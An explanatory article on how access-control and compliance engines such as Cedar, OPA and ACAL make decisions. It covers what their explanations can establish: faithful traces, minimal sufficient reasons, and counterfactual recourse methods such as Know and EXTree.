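# What explanations of automated access and compliance decisions can and cannot establish

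## How automated systems decide access, and what an explanation can claim

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which resource, such as who may open a file, deploy a program or move money. In most organisations, software makes these decisions when each request is made, using rules people wrote in advance. Automated governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software applies an organisation's access rules and controls, and collects evidence that people followed them. A growing share of this software attaches an explanation to each decision, which may be the name of a rule, a suggestion about what to fix, a score for each input, or a paragraph written by a language model.

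The requester is the person or program whose request the software decides. The operator is the person who runs the system or reviews its decisions, and who may overrule them. If both read "Denied: training out of date", the requester may conclude that a training course will fix the problem, while the operator may conclude that the training record is correct and the refusal sensible. The message could accurately report what the software did without supporting either conclusion.

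### One request, from click to log entry

Take a finance department with the following policy.

- Analysts may export finance data.
- No rule gives contractors that permission.
- Lapsed training forbids export.
- An unmanaged device, meaning one outside the company's own administration, forbids export.

If any forbid rule matches a request, the software denies it, even if other rules permit it. For example, an analyst whose training has lapsed asks to export a finance file from an unmanaged laptop, and the software denies the request.

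Several components were involved in that refusal. The click first reaches the finance application, which holds the export and requests a decision from another program. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a reference document from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "policy enforcement point" for the component that blocks or releases the action and "policy decision point" for the program that computes the answer. The policy decision point, or policy engine, takes a request and a policy and returns allow or deny.

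The engine needs facts to make a decision, and a policy information point supplies them. In the analyst's case, the job role might come from the personnel system, the training status from the training department's records, and the device status from the tool that tracks laptops, so each fact would have a different owner. Hu and colleagues describe the same arrangement, with a security office responsible for clearances and human resources for names. They also allow for fetching attributes in advance and caching them to save time, so the training status the engine reads in the afternoon may date from that morning.

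The engine evaluates the rules and returns a denial, the application blocks the export, and the system writes a log entry. A good entry is a decision record containing the stored inputs, the policy version, the outcome and the reasons, but many logs contain less. Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation can lose accountability altogether if it bases decisions on attributes without tying each request and decision to a particular user.

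Splitting the engine from the application makes decisions harder to explain. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardised the messages between the two, so that neither depends on how the other works inside. OpenID, the standards body behind the specification, models those messages with a subject, an action, a resource, a context and a decision. Engineers can therefore swap one engine for another, but the application that shows the analyst a refusal may receive nothing beyond the refusal. Unless the engine sends a reason with the decision, somebody has to work it out afterwards.

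### Roles, attributes and the order of the rules

Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, so a manager can open one set of files and an analyst another. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) bases decisions on any recorded characteristic of the requester, the resource or the surroundings, including the time, the location and the current threat level. Hu and colleagues treat RBAC as roughly a special case of ABAC in which the role is the only attribute used.

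The finance policy shows why an organisation might want the wider version. Roles alone can express the analysts' permission, but to express the rest, administrators would need a role such as "analyst with current training on a managed device", whose membership would change whenever somebody switched laptops. This problem is known as role explosion, the term Hu and colleagues use. Attributes avoid it but make refusals harder to explain, because several conditions can fail at once, whereas a refusal under roles usually means that the person lacks a role.

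When several rules bear on one request, the engine needs a fixed way to combine them. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does it in this order:

1. If any forbid rule matches, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The last step is default deny, which is why the finance policy needs no rule against contractors. In the whole scheme, called deny-overrides, the engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Engineers at AWS report that they used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine has these properties and that the order in which it evaluates the rules never changes its decision.

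Cedar returns each decision with a list of the rules that determined it. The list contains the matching permit rules if the request was allowed and the matching forbid rules if it was denied. If no rule matched, the request is denied and the list is empty. Cedar's documentation on policy construction distinguishes an explicit deny, in which a rule blocked the request, from an implicit deny, in which nothing permitted it. Someone explaining an explicit deny can cite the rule responsible, but for an implicit deny they can say only that no rule permitted the request.

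If a rule fails to evaluate, for instance because an attribute is missing, Cedar skips it and reports the error separately. The designers chose this so that adding one broken rule to a hundred working ones could not shut down an entire application. However, Cedar can also skip a forbid rule this way and approve a request that the rule might have blocked. An explanation that named only the permit rule would be accurate, but it would omit the skipped forbid rule, which is what an operator most needs to know about.

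Other systems make part of the decision outside the engine. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft successor to XACML, a long-standing standard for access policies. Its version of deny-overrides does not deny when no rule applies. In one worked example, the policy permits anyone with an email address at a medical company, and a patient with an outside address asks for his own record. The engine returns "NotApplicable", and an enforcement point biased towards denial then refuses the request, so it would be false to tell the patient that a rule blocked him.

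OASIS lets a policy attach obligations to a permission, such as emailing the patient whenever a physician writes to the record. The enforcement point must refuse access unless it can interpret and carry out those obligations. The engine that evaluates the policy may therefore return a permit while the physician is refused access. An explanation drawn from the engine alone would explain the permit rather than the refusal.

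### Where organisations use such decisions, and who asks about them

Opening a file is the simplest case. GRC software also handles access requests, in which someone asks for a permission they lack and a human or automated approver approves or denies it. OpenID's profile for such requests specifies that an approval does not itself permit access (OpenID, 2026). The enforcement point normally has to ask the engine for a new decision, so there are two decisions, each with its own reasons.

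In an access review, a manager periodically confirms or revokes the access that people already hold. These reviews exist because permissions accumulate. Hu and colleagues note that where administrators keep lists of named users, people gain more and more privileges over the years if old entries are not removed.

The same kind of policy system also controls software releases and payments. Manning's *The building blocks of policy*, a textbook chapter on Cedar, describes an invented company whose engineers may deploy code only from company-managed devices, and only when on call or during business hours. For payments, OASIS gives the example of a high-value transaction that needs approval from more than one person, each acting in a different capacity. A policy might also add a customer's credit limit to the account balance and compare the sum with the amount of the transaction. A payment can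 therefore be held because the amount exceeds that sum or because an approval is missing. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies default deny and forbid-overrides to requests from AI agents, with conditions that can refer to the parameters of the tool an agent is trying to use.

Written rules produce the decision in all of these cases, but other arrangements exist. *Machine Learning in Access Control*, a survey of research from 2006 through 2024, distinguishes work in which machine learning helps people write, extract or check policies from work in which a trained model replaces the policy and grants or denies access. The survey lists the opacity of such models among the field's open problems. In a common compromise between the two, a model flags or summarises and a person decides.

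Aadithya Francis, an identity-management engineer with twenty years' experience, argued for that compromise in a May 2026 opinion article for the security certification body ISC2. He wrote that approvers are overwhelmed and that reviewers rubber-stamp because they have no time to do otherwise. He reports success with models that pick out unusual access and with generative AI that summarises a pending decision for the reviewer. The article is one practitioner's account and gives no figures, but it fairly describes the setting in which many explanations now appear.

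What people need from an explanation depends on their role. Chowdary and Sural (2026), in *EXTree*, a proposal for explaining attribute-based denials, start from two questions that refused users ask, which are why they were denied and what they need to change. An operator deciding whether to let the decision stand needs to know what the software took into account and whether anything relevant was missing. An auditor working months later wants to trace a decision to the policy and facts in force at the time. Francis describes this need from the side of the person being audited, asking how he could defend a user's privileged permission if he could not say why the user had kept it. In some settings, the law also requires reasons.

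These needs can conflict. A full explanation helps an honest analyst, but it also helps an intruder looking for a way in. Chowdary and Sural address this with a visibility function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of attribute and reader. At 1 the reader may learn everything about the attribute, and at 0 nothing. An administrator and a refused user could then receive different but true explanations of the same denial, though the user's would be incomplete, perhaps badly so.

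### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc

An explanation can be convincing without being correct, and the research literature has established terms for this distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that they found other researchers conflating. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and a plausible explanation convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either property without the other.

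Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. One component makes the prediction, and a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a justification. The second component has learned what good justifications look like, but nothing in its training ties it to what the first component did. They think the worst case may be when someone with power is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the accompanying text is the model's reasoning.

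Jacovi and Goldberg reject helpfulness to users as a test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the basis for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

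A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate step produces after the decision. The term has a bad reputation, mostly because researchers have so often applied it to methods that approximate an opaque model from outside. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because such approximations discard information, the explanation must fail to match the model for some inputs. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for such models, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

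That argument depends on approximation, but written rules can be explained without it. An auditor can rerun the engine on the analyst's stored attributes and the policy version in force that day, then see which rules matched. This explanation is post-hoc, but it can be exact. In an engine like Cedar's, the order of evaluation does not affect the result, so the auditor can ignore it. The rerun must use the original inputs, however. If the analyst renewed her training that evening, a rerun on current data would not explain the original decision.

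Even an explanation built into the system from the start needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified, and give the example of attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that show how much it relies on each word. Some researchers had accepted these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. The same caution applies, less strongly, to rules. A log message that a programmer wrote by hand next to a rule can become inaccurate when somebody edits the rule without updating the message.

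One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath existing tests is that two models that always make the same decisions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. They set out this assumption without defending it, and it fits access policies badly. A second finance department could merge its two forbid rules into one, blocking export if training has lapsed or the device is unmanaged, and still make exactly the same decisions as the first. A report of which rule fired would differ between the two departments, and both reports would be correct. "What produced the decision" can mean the text of the rule or the facts that mattered, and it helps to distinguish the two.

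### Five things an explanation may seem to establish

A reader may take an explanation of an access decision to support any of five claims:

1. This rule, or this model, produced the outcome.
2. These facts forced it.
3. This change would reverse it.
4. The facts that went in were true.
5. The decision served the policy's purpose.

In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo that belongs to Kevin and is tagged "Private" and "Work". One rule permits Jane to do anything with this photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". Two other rules, one about holiday pictures and one about editing tags, do not apply to her request. The engine denies the request and returns the identifier of the privacy rule.

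That identifier alone establishes only the claim about the rule. To find the facts behind the decision, somebody has to open the rule and see what it tested: the action was viewing, the photo had the "Private" tag, and Jane was not its owner. Given those facts, the engine must deny access whatever else is true, even though Jane is in Kevin's group of friends. A set of facts that guarantees a decision, but would no longer do so if any of them were removed, is called a minimal sufficient reason.

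The privacy rule alone does not determine what would reverse the denial. If Kevin removed the "Private" tag, Jane would get in, but only because a different rule permits her by name. The privacy rule would block a stranger on the same facts, but removing the tag would not let him in, because no rule permits him. Two requesters can therefore receive identical and completely faithful explanations of their denials and need different changes. Recourse is a change the requester can make that turns the denial into an approval of the same request. Removing the tag would not count as recourse for Jane, because that change is up to Kevin.

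All three claims concern the engine's own computation, so for written rules the policy and the inputs are enough to check them. They are not enough to check whether the inputs are true. The engine receives the "Private" tag, but nothing in the tag shows whether Kevin chose it or an automated scanner applied it by mistake. Hu and colleagues suggest recording which authority supplied an attribute's value, how fresh it is, and how often somebody validates it. A policy can use a confidence score based on this information as an input. They also describe cryptographic signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered a resource's attributes. These safeguards help, but a signature doesn't show that the original value was correct. If the training department was slow to record the analyst's course, "denied because training has lapsed" would accurately describe the engine's computation even though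 the analyst's training was up to date.

The claim about purpose is the furthest from what an engine can compute. Policies begin as sentences about what an organisation wants, and someone has to translate them into rules that a machine can enforce. Hu and colleagues observe that these sentences may be ambiguous and hard to encode, and that organisations may use different words for the same thing, such as "Job Lead" and "Task Lead". If the translation is wrong, the engine can still apply the resulting rules correctly.

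The explanation does not show whether anyone intended to deny Jane access to the photo. One rule gives her, by name, every right over it, but the privacy rule overrides that permission. The privacy rule's author may have meant it to block such exceptions, which is what Cedar's designers intend forbid rules to do. Or Kevin may have wanted Jane to see the photo and not realised that the privacy rule would override his permission. The engine would return the same denial, with the same rule attached, in either case.

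## Explanations computed from written rules

Cedar returned one rule's identifier with Jane's denial because only one forbid rule matched her request. Such reports are the simplest explanations that software can compute from written rules, and they involve no estimation. Engines differ in how much they report, often for reasons unrelated to explanation, such as speed.

### What engines report about their own decisions

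Both forbid rules match the finance analyst's request. Cedar evaluates every policy it receives before combining the results, so an operator looking at her denial would see both rules.

Some engines stop as soon as further work cannot change the answer. Some programs that call Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, can wait only about a millisecond for a decision. The OPA documentation page *Policy Performance* describes a shortcut called early exit. If several rules would all produce the same value, OPA stops at the first one that holds.

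Suppose the finance department writes its two prohibitions as separate rules that each set "deny" to true. The engine can stop once it finds that the analyst's training has lapsed, without evaluating the device rule. Its record would then correctly list the lapsed training but omit the device problem. The analyst could take the course, try again and be refused because of the device.

The department could instead write each rule to add a message to a set of denial messages. The engine then evaluates both rules and returns both messages, because early exit does not apply when further rules might add to the set. If the finance application refuses whenever the set contains a message, its decisions are the same either way. The number of reasons the operator receives therefore depends on a programming choice, which whoever wrote the rules may have made without considering explanations.

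OPA can also log its decisions. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry can include the input, the result, the time and the revision of the policy in force. In the page's sample entry, the input is a program's request to read "/salary/bob" and the result is "true", but the entry doesn't identify the rule that allowed it. OPA can add the identifiers of the rules it evaluated successfully, though normally only if the people who wrote the rules gave them identifiers. Administrators can mask fields, drop whole classes of entries, or limit the number of entries per second, in which case OPA discards the excess. OPA may therefore have made a decision even if the log has no entry for it.

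For more detail, an operator can request a trace. The *REST API Reference* for Open Policy Agent (OPA) describes it as a list of events, each recording that the engine entered a rule, evaluated an expression, found an expression false, finished a rule successfully or went back to try other values. Each event includes the expression or rule and the values of its variables at that moment. The operator can limit the list to failures or to notes, which OPA's *Tracing* describes as messages that authors write into the policy to appear in the trace. A full trace is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since it records the computation itself. But its format suits programmers debugging a policy, and OPA produces it only on request.

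Requesters usually see much less. Most AWS refusals follow a template given in *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*. For an explicit denial, the message contains the words "with an explicit deny in a" followed by a type of policy. For an implicit denial, it states that no policy of a given type allows the action. The type matters because AWS can apply several layers of policy to one request, including policies for the user and the resource and limits for the whole organisation.

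If more than one type of policy denies a request, AWS names only one type in the error message. If several policies of the same type deny it, AWS does not specify how many. AWS advises administrators to review all applicable policies, not just the one in the message. An administrator who fixes only the type of policy named in the message may find that another type still blocks the user.

AWS added the type of policy to these messages in 2021, according to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*. In January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that messages would also include the identifier of the exact policy behind an explicit denial, but only within the same account or organisation. The identifier points to a whole policy, so the administrator still has to search it for the statement that denied the action.

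### Denials with no rule behind them

The finance policy also refuses a contractor with current training and a managed laptop. The denial is implicit because no permit rule covers the request, so an explanation can cite only the absence of such a rule.

Such an explanation can go out of date more easily than one for an explicit denial. Cedar's designers point out that people can understand a forbid rule without knowing what permit rules exist now or are added later. "Lapsed training forbids export" will explain the analyst's denial until somebody changes that rule, whatever else the department permits. The contractor's explanation would stop being true as soon as somebody wrote a permit rule covering contractors.

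A tool can explain a default denial more fully by showing what would have permitted the request. Oso, another authorisation product, has a debugging tool that displays every path a check could take, with the facts each path requires and the facts that match. For the finance policy, the result would be short and useful because the only path requires the analyst role. An organisation with hundreds of permit rules could get hundreds of failed paths, most of them irrelevant to the contractor's request.

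Chowdary and Sural narrow the search by arranging permit rules as a tree, in which each branch tests an attribute. Their system has no forbid rules, so it denies a request only when no further branch matches. They start the explanation from the deepest point the request reached. This suits requests that narrowly failed, the case they designed it for, but the deepest point depends partly on the order in which the tree tests the attributes.

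### The facts that force a decision

A list of rules changes if somebody merges two rules into one, even when the decisions stay the same. A minimal sufficient reason avoids this problem because it depends only on which requests the policy allows.

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether language models can find such reasons, defines the concept formally. Let F be the set of facts in a request and g(x) the policy's decision on request x.

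- A set of facts S, drawn from F, is **sufficient** for the decision on x if g(x′) = g(x) for every possible request x′ that has the same values as x for all the facts in S.
- S is a **minimal sufficient reason** if it is sufficient and no proper subset of S is sufficient.

The finance policy depends on three facts (role, training and device), each with two possible values. That gives eight possible requests, few enough to work through by hand.

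| Role | Training | Device | Decision | Rules Cedar would list | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| analyst | current | managed | allow | analyst permit | {role, training, device} |
| analyst | current | unmanaged | deny | device forbid | {device} |
| analyst | lapsed | managed | deny | training forbid | {training} |
| analyst | lapsed | unmanaged | deny | training forbid, device forbid | {training} and {device} |
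| contractor | current | managed | deny | none | {role} |
| contractor | current | unmanaged | deny | device forbid | {role} and {device} |
| contractor | lapsed | managed | deny | training forbid | {role} and {training} |
| contractor | lapsed | unmanaged | deny | training forbid, device forbid | {role}, {training} and {device} |

The denied analyst is in the fourth row. Four of the eight requests have lapsed training, and the policy denies all four, so lapsed training is enough by itself for a denial. The same is true of an unmanaged device, so she has two separate reasons for her denial. The contractor who meets every other condition is denied only because of the role. The single approval depends on all three facts, because changing any one of them produces a denial.

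Cedar lists every forbid rule that matched, but in the last three rows it doesn't report that no permit rule matched. Those requests would be denied by default even without the forbid rules. Similarly, if a stranger asked to see Kevin's photo, Cedar would list the privacy rule but omit the default denial. A contractor who saw only the device rule might get a managed laptop and still be denied.

Cedar's explanation of the approval is also incomplete. It lists the analyst permit rule, which tests only the role, but the approval also depended on the training and the device, because a problem with either would have triggered a forbid rule. An operator who read "analysts may export" and checked only the role would have left the other two facts unchecked.

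A rule can also test more facts than the decision needed. Suppose every user is either an analyst or a contractor, and one forbid rule blocks analysts with lapsed training while another blocks contractors with lapsed training. The trace for an analyst would identify a rule that tests both role and training, even though lapsed training alone would force the denial.

Changing one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes can miss every reason for a denial. The analyst was denied because her training wasn't current and her laptop wasn't managed. If only her training were current, the device rule would still block her, and if only her laptop were managed, the training rule would. Becoming a contractor would give her one more reason for denial.

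This failure follows from the definition. If changing one fact alone can reverse the decision, no set of facts without it is sufficient, so every minimal sufficient reason must contain it. If changing it alone cannot reverse the decision, the remaining facts are sufficient, and at least one minimal sufficient reason leaves it out. Changing one fact at a time therefore finds only the facts that all the minimal sufficient reasons share, and the analyst's two reasons share none. The test gives a complete reason only when there is just one minimal sufficient reason, as there is for four of the eight requests.

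Arunkumar and colleagues examined the same test on GlassGate, a larger policy that they wrote for a gateway controlling which tools an AI agent may use. GlassGate has ten facts per request and 124,416 possible requests. Its engine checks nine rules in order and stops at the first match, so it can identify only one rule per decision. Yet 52% of the possible requests have more than one minimal sufficient reason. On a sample of 64 decisions, changing one fact at a time gave an exact reason in 52% of cases, after 28 trial requests per decision. (The two percentages need not add up to 100, because the researchers balanced the sample by decision and by the size of the reason.)

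The results also depend on which requests count as possible. Suppose the company gives managed laptops only to analysts. A contractor could then never make a request from a managed laptop, so current training and a managed device would guarantee approval, and the reason would contain two facts instead of three. Whoever computes the reasons has to decide whether to include combinations of facts that the policy can evaluate but that never occur in the organisation.

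### Finding a reason by deletion

The deletion algorithm finds one minimal sufficient reason as follows:

1. Start with all the facts in the request.
2. Pick a fact and check whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, delete the fact. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Continue until every fact has had one turn.

Applied to the denied analyst in the order role, training, device, it runs like this:

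- **Role:** Check {training, device}. The policy denies both requests that combine lapsed training with an unmanaged device, so the algorithm deletes role.
- **Training:** Check {device}. The policy denies all four requests from unmanaged devices, so the algorithm deletes training.
- **Device:** Check the empty set. This would be sufficient only if the policy denied all eight requests, but it allows one, so the algorithm keeps device.

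The algorithm returns {device}. If it had tried device before training, it would have returned {training}. It returns only one reason, which depends on the order of the checks, so an operator who wants all the reasons has to search further.

One pass is enough because removing more facts from an insufficient set can never make it sufficient, so a fact the algorithm has to keep stays necessary after later deletions. The algorithm therefore makes exactly one sufficiency check per fact, or ten for GlassGate. The resulting reason is minimal, meaning that no fact can be removed from it, but another reason may contain fewer facts. On the 64 sampled GlassGate decisions, the algorithm's reasons contained on average 0.27 more facts than the smallest available.

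In a worked example from Arunkumar and colleagues, an AI agent tries to email credentials and personal data to a public web domain, and the policy blocks it. The request also records a destructive intent, no authentication and two earlier violations. After ten checks, the algorithm keeps only the tool, the target domain and the presence of credentials.

The other facts look relevant because they appear in other blocking rules, but none of those rules matches this request. The researchers call such facts distractors and found an average of 3.55 per blocked request. Neither the destructive intent nor the earlier violations affected the decision, though an explanation that mentioned them might well convince an operator.

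Few checks are needed, but a single check can take a lot of computation because it covers every possible request that shares the chosen facts. In the analyst's case, the three checks cover two, four and eight requests. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible requests, so a policy with 30 such facts has more than a billion. Arunkumar and colleagues computed exact answers because they could enumerate every possible GlassGate request. They acknowledge that this limits their method to facts with a fixed list of values, which would exclude a payment policy that tests exact amounts.

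Software can sometimes check whether a chosen set of facts is sufficient for a decision without listing every possible request. It translates the policy into logic and searches for a counterexample, a request that shares those facts but gets the opposite decision. This often works well, but no known method is fast for every policy. Even checking whether the empty set of facts is sufficient means determining whether a logical formula has the same value for all inputs, a standard hard problem in computer science.

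For an explicit denial, the deletion algorithm can start with the facts tested by a matching forbid rule instead of the whole request, because those facts are already sufficient for the denial. GlassGate's blocking rules test two or three facts each, so at most three checks would be enough. This shortcut doesn't work for GlassGate's approvals, because the facts have to rule out all eight blocking rules. Minimal sufficient reasons contain two or three facts for its blocks and three to six for its approvals. Default denials in a default-deny system present the same difficulty, since the facts have to rule out every permit rule.

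### Explanations as logical proofs

Researchers have used logic to explain access decisions since at least the early 2000s. Marfia's 2014 conference paper, *Using Abductive and Inductive Inference to Generate Policy Explanations*, describes two earlier systems. KNOW, which Kapadia and colleagues published in 2004, used decision diagrams to tell users who were refused access which changes would get them permission. In 2006, Bonatti, Olmedilla and Peer used abduction to explain decisions in a policy language called Protune. Abduction means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would produce it.

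Marfia's method expresses the rules, the roles and the facts about people as an ontology, a collection of logical statements from which software can derive others. The software grants access if it can derive that the user can perform the action. It refuses if it can derive that the user cannot, or if it can derive neither. To explain a derived result, it looks for a justification, a minimal subset of the statements from which the result follows.

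In one example, a chief executive asks to read a management document. The justification consists of three statements:

- Level B users can read the document.
- Level A users have all the privileges of Level B users.
- The chief executive is a Level A user.

A justification includes rules as well as facts, so it changes if somebody rewrites the rules, unlike a minimal sufficient reason. But it lets the reader follow the argument from the policy to the decision.

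A default denial has no derivation to explain, so Marfia compares the requester with people who have access. It finds the justifications for their access and adds the requester's values for the same roles and attributes. The refused contractor in the finance department would learn that analysts can export and that his role is contractor. This account is correct and fairly helpful when there are few ways to gain access.

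Marfia recognised that exact explanations could become unreadable if they involved too many policies, and proposed a statistical alternative for such cases. The software looks for attributes that often accompany access. In an example with nine people in the ontology, a Level C manager is refused a document. All three people with the Level B role can read it, so the software reports that Level B accompanies the permission with 100% confidence and "may be a necessary condition".

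The calculation measures what share of Level B users have access, which bears on whether Level B is enough for access, not whether it is necessary. If a separate rule also allowed some Level C auditors to read the document, confidence would remain at 100%, even though Level B would not be necessary. Marfia does advise treating these explanations with caution and preferring the exact method where practical.

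Marfia left the method's speed on large collections of policies and its usefulness to real users for later work. Twelve years later, Chowdary and Sural wrote that decision diagrams and a related logical technique, answer set programming, often add computational overhead. Their own search for changes that would turn a denial into an approval is exponential in the worst case, so they limit how far it goes.

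### What an exact explanation takes for granted

For written rules, a complete trace establishes which rules applied to the recorded inputs, and a minimal sufficient reason establishes which facts forced the outcome. A request may have several such reasons, and any change that reverses the decision must undo all of them. The analyst, for example, would need both current training and a managed device, but the reasons don't establish whether she can arrange either.

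All of this depends on which policies the engine received. Cedar's documentation says that supplying every policy and all the data may be too difficult or resource-intensive, in which case the application has to select the relevant ones. If the finance application failed to supply the device rule, the engine could approve an export from an unmanaged laptop. Its trace would be accurate for the policies it received but would not show that one was missing.

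Minimal sufficient reasons help an operator decide which inputs to verify, though they can't show whether any are wrong. If the training department had failed to record the analyst's course, correcting the record would not change the decision while her laptop remained unmanaged. An approval under the finance policy, however, depends on all three facts, so an error in any of them could have let through an export that the policy was meant to stop.

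An exact explanation also does not show that a rule expresses what its author meant. According to AWS, the names of condition keys in its policies are not case sensitive, so a condition on "foo" also matches "Foo" and "FOO", and a request containing several such keys may be denied unexpectedly. The denial message could correctly identify the policy responsible even if the policy's author had only one of those keys in mind.

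Finally, the engine's decision does not establish what happened to the file. With Cedar, the application has to call the engine and act on its decision, and a programmer might get either step wrong. Cedar's design also allows an application to read the list of evaluation errors and make a different decision from the engine's. To find out whether the analyst's export went ahead, an auditor would need evidence from the finance application, such as its record of completed exports.

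## Telling a denied requester what would have to change

The finance analyst has lapsed training and an unmanaged laptop, and either is enough for the policy to deny her export. A refusal message could list those reasons and leave her to work out the remedy, or it could state the remedy: "This export would go ahead if your training were current and your laptop were managed." Researchers call the second a counterfactual explanation because it describes a request that differs from the one she made.

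With eight possible requests, anyone can find the remedy by looking for the approved row in the table. A policy with dozens of attributes may have many ways to turn a denial into an approval, most of them useless to the requester. The analyst might renew her training in an afternoon, but she can't change her role to chief executive. Software that suggests changes therefore needs to estimate how hard each change is and search the policy for an easy one.

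### Decision diagrams and the cheapest change

Kapadia and Sampemane developed the early system Know with Roy Campbell (*Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, 2004). It pairs ordered binary decision diagrams with cost functions. They designed it for permissions that depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, which can change without the user noticing. Know also has a meta-policy, a set of rules about how much of the access policy each message may reveal.

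A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. In an ordered one, every path makes the tests in the same order. The finance policy needs only three:

1. Is the requester an analyst? If not, deny.
2. Is the training current? If not, deny.
3. Is the device managed? If not, deny. If so, allow.

Such a diagram turns the search for a change into a route-planning problem. The software gives each branch a difficulty score, which is zero if the branch matches the requester's facts and otherwise reflects how hard that fact is to change. It then looks for the route to "allow" with the lowest total score. Suppose the finance department rates renewing training at 20, obtaining a managed laptop at 30 and changing role at 80. The analyst's lowest-scoring route totals 0 + 20 + 30 = 50, and it requires her to renew her training and obtain a managed laptop.

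The diagram covers the whole policy, including the forbid rules, so any route that ends in "allow" leads to a real approval. The analyst could never be told to fix only her training. However, some policies produce enormous diagrams, and a poor test order can make a small diagram large. Chowdary and Sural argue that reasoning over an entire policy limits Know in large deployments, but they compared only versions of their own system and did not test it against Know.

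### How EXTree searches for a change

The search through EXTree, Chowdary and Sural's tree of permit rules, covers only part of the policy. It starts at the deepest point the refused request reached and can move up the tree without penalty or down a branch, with a penalty if the branch requires a value the requester doesn't have. Limits on the distance from the starting point and the number of attributes changed keep the search short.

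The organisation sets the costs. Chowdary and Sural suggest defaults of 0 to 40 for conditions in the environment, 50 to 90 for attributes of the user and 80 to 100 for attributes of the resource. The low range for the environment makes sense because conditions such as the time of day, which a requester cannot control, often change by themselves, and waiting takes little effort.

Their worked example concerns a manager in human resources (HR) with medium clearance. One rule permits HR managers with low clearance, so the system refuses him. Changing department costs 50, clearance 70 and role 80. Chowdary and Sural compare four ways of searching:

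- **Depth-first** follows one branch as far as it can and stops at the first approval. It suggests lowering the clearance, at a cost of 70.
- **Depth-best** searches in the same order but goes through every candidate within the depth limit and keeps the cheapest. It gives the same answer here.
- **Change-first** always continues from the cheapest set of changes found so far and stops at the first approval. It suggests moving from HR to Finance, at a cost of 50.
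- **Change-best** searches in that order but goes through every candidate within the limits. It also suggests the move to Finance.

Few managers would change department to open a document, and asking for a lower clearance would be stranger still. In a real organisation, a rule that admits managers with low clearance and refuses those with medium clearance would look like a mistake. The advice might then be more useful to the operator than to the manager. (The move to Finance also depends on a rule that is missing from the three listed for the example.)

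The largest test used an artificial policy with 2,000 rules and 22 attributes. Change-first worked best on a tree that tested the attributes hardest to change near the top. It found a change for every refused request in an average of 2.4 milliseconds, while change-best took 29.6 milliseconds to find changes of the same average difficulty. This arrangement helps because a refused request has usually passed the tests near the top, so the remaining tests concern attributes that are easier to change. When Chowdary and Sural arranged the tree by entropy, a standard method that favours attributes which split the cases evenly, change-first found changes for only 82% of requests, and those changes were more than twice as difficult.

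Even the good tree required about four changes per request on this policy, which is a lot for someone who wants to open a file. The results were more practical on a small healthcare policy with six rules, where requests needed 1.36 changes on average.

The healthcare results also show that change-best's exhaustive search finds the best change only for a given tree, and can miss lower-cost changes that a different arrangement of the tree makes reachable. With hard attributes at the top of the tree, change-best gave an average cost of 88.64. Change-first, on a tree for the same policy with easy attributes at the top, gave an average of 75.45 and needed exactly one change per request.

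The finance analyst already satisfies the department's only permit rule. EXTree has no forbid rules, so its tree would approve her request and find nothing to change. The department could avoid this by rewriting its policy as a single permit rule for analysts with current training and managed devices. That is easy with three facts but gets harder with more forbid rules. Chowdary and Sural leave deny-overrides for future work and did not test EXTree's advice on users.

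The estimates of how hard each change would be also depend on people being able to change one attribute without affecting the others. The manager who moves to Finance might lose his clearance along with his old job, and his request might then be denied despite the predicted approval.

### Why a true reason can leave the request denied

Most refusal messages give a reason but don't say what the requester would have to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes how this can fail. A family applies for public housing in the United States with net assets above $100,000 and ownership of a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission, but the explanation mentions only the assets. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the home.

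The explanation was true, cited the correct regulation, and was faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since the rule about assets did produce a denial. It lacked what Arunkumar calls recourse validity. Arunkumar defined this property to test explanations written by language models, but it applies equally to messages that a programmer wrote by hand.

The definition first separates the facts that state what the requester is asking for, which Arunkumar calls goal features. The analyst's goal is to export the finance file. If the department also let her view the file on screen, "ask to view it instead" would lead to an approval, but of a different request, so the definition keeps goal features fixed.

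As before, g(x) is the policy's decision on a request x. Let G be the goal features, and C the facts that an explanation cites as reasons for a denial. Removing the goal features from C leaves Δ, the cited facts that the requester may change. The explanation has **recourse validity** if there is a possible request y such that:

- y has the same values as x for every fact outside Δ, and
- g(y) = allow.

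An explanation has this property if some change to only the facts it cites would get the same request approved. The property is undefined if the explanation cites no facts, or if the goal features alone force the denial, since no advice could then help.

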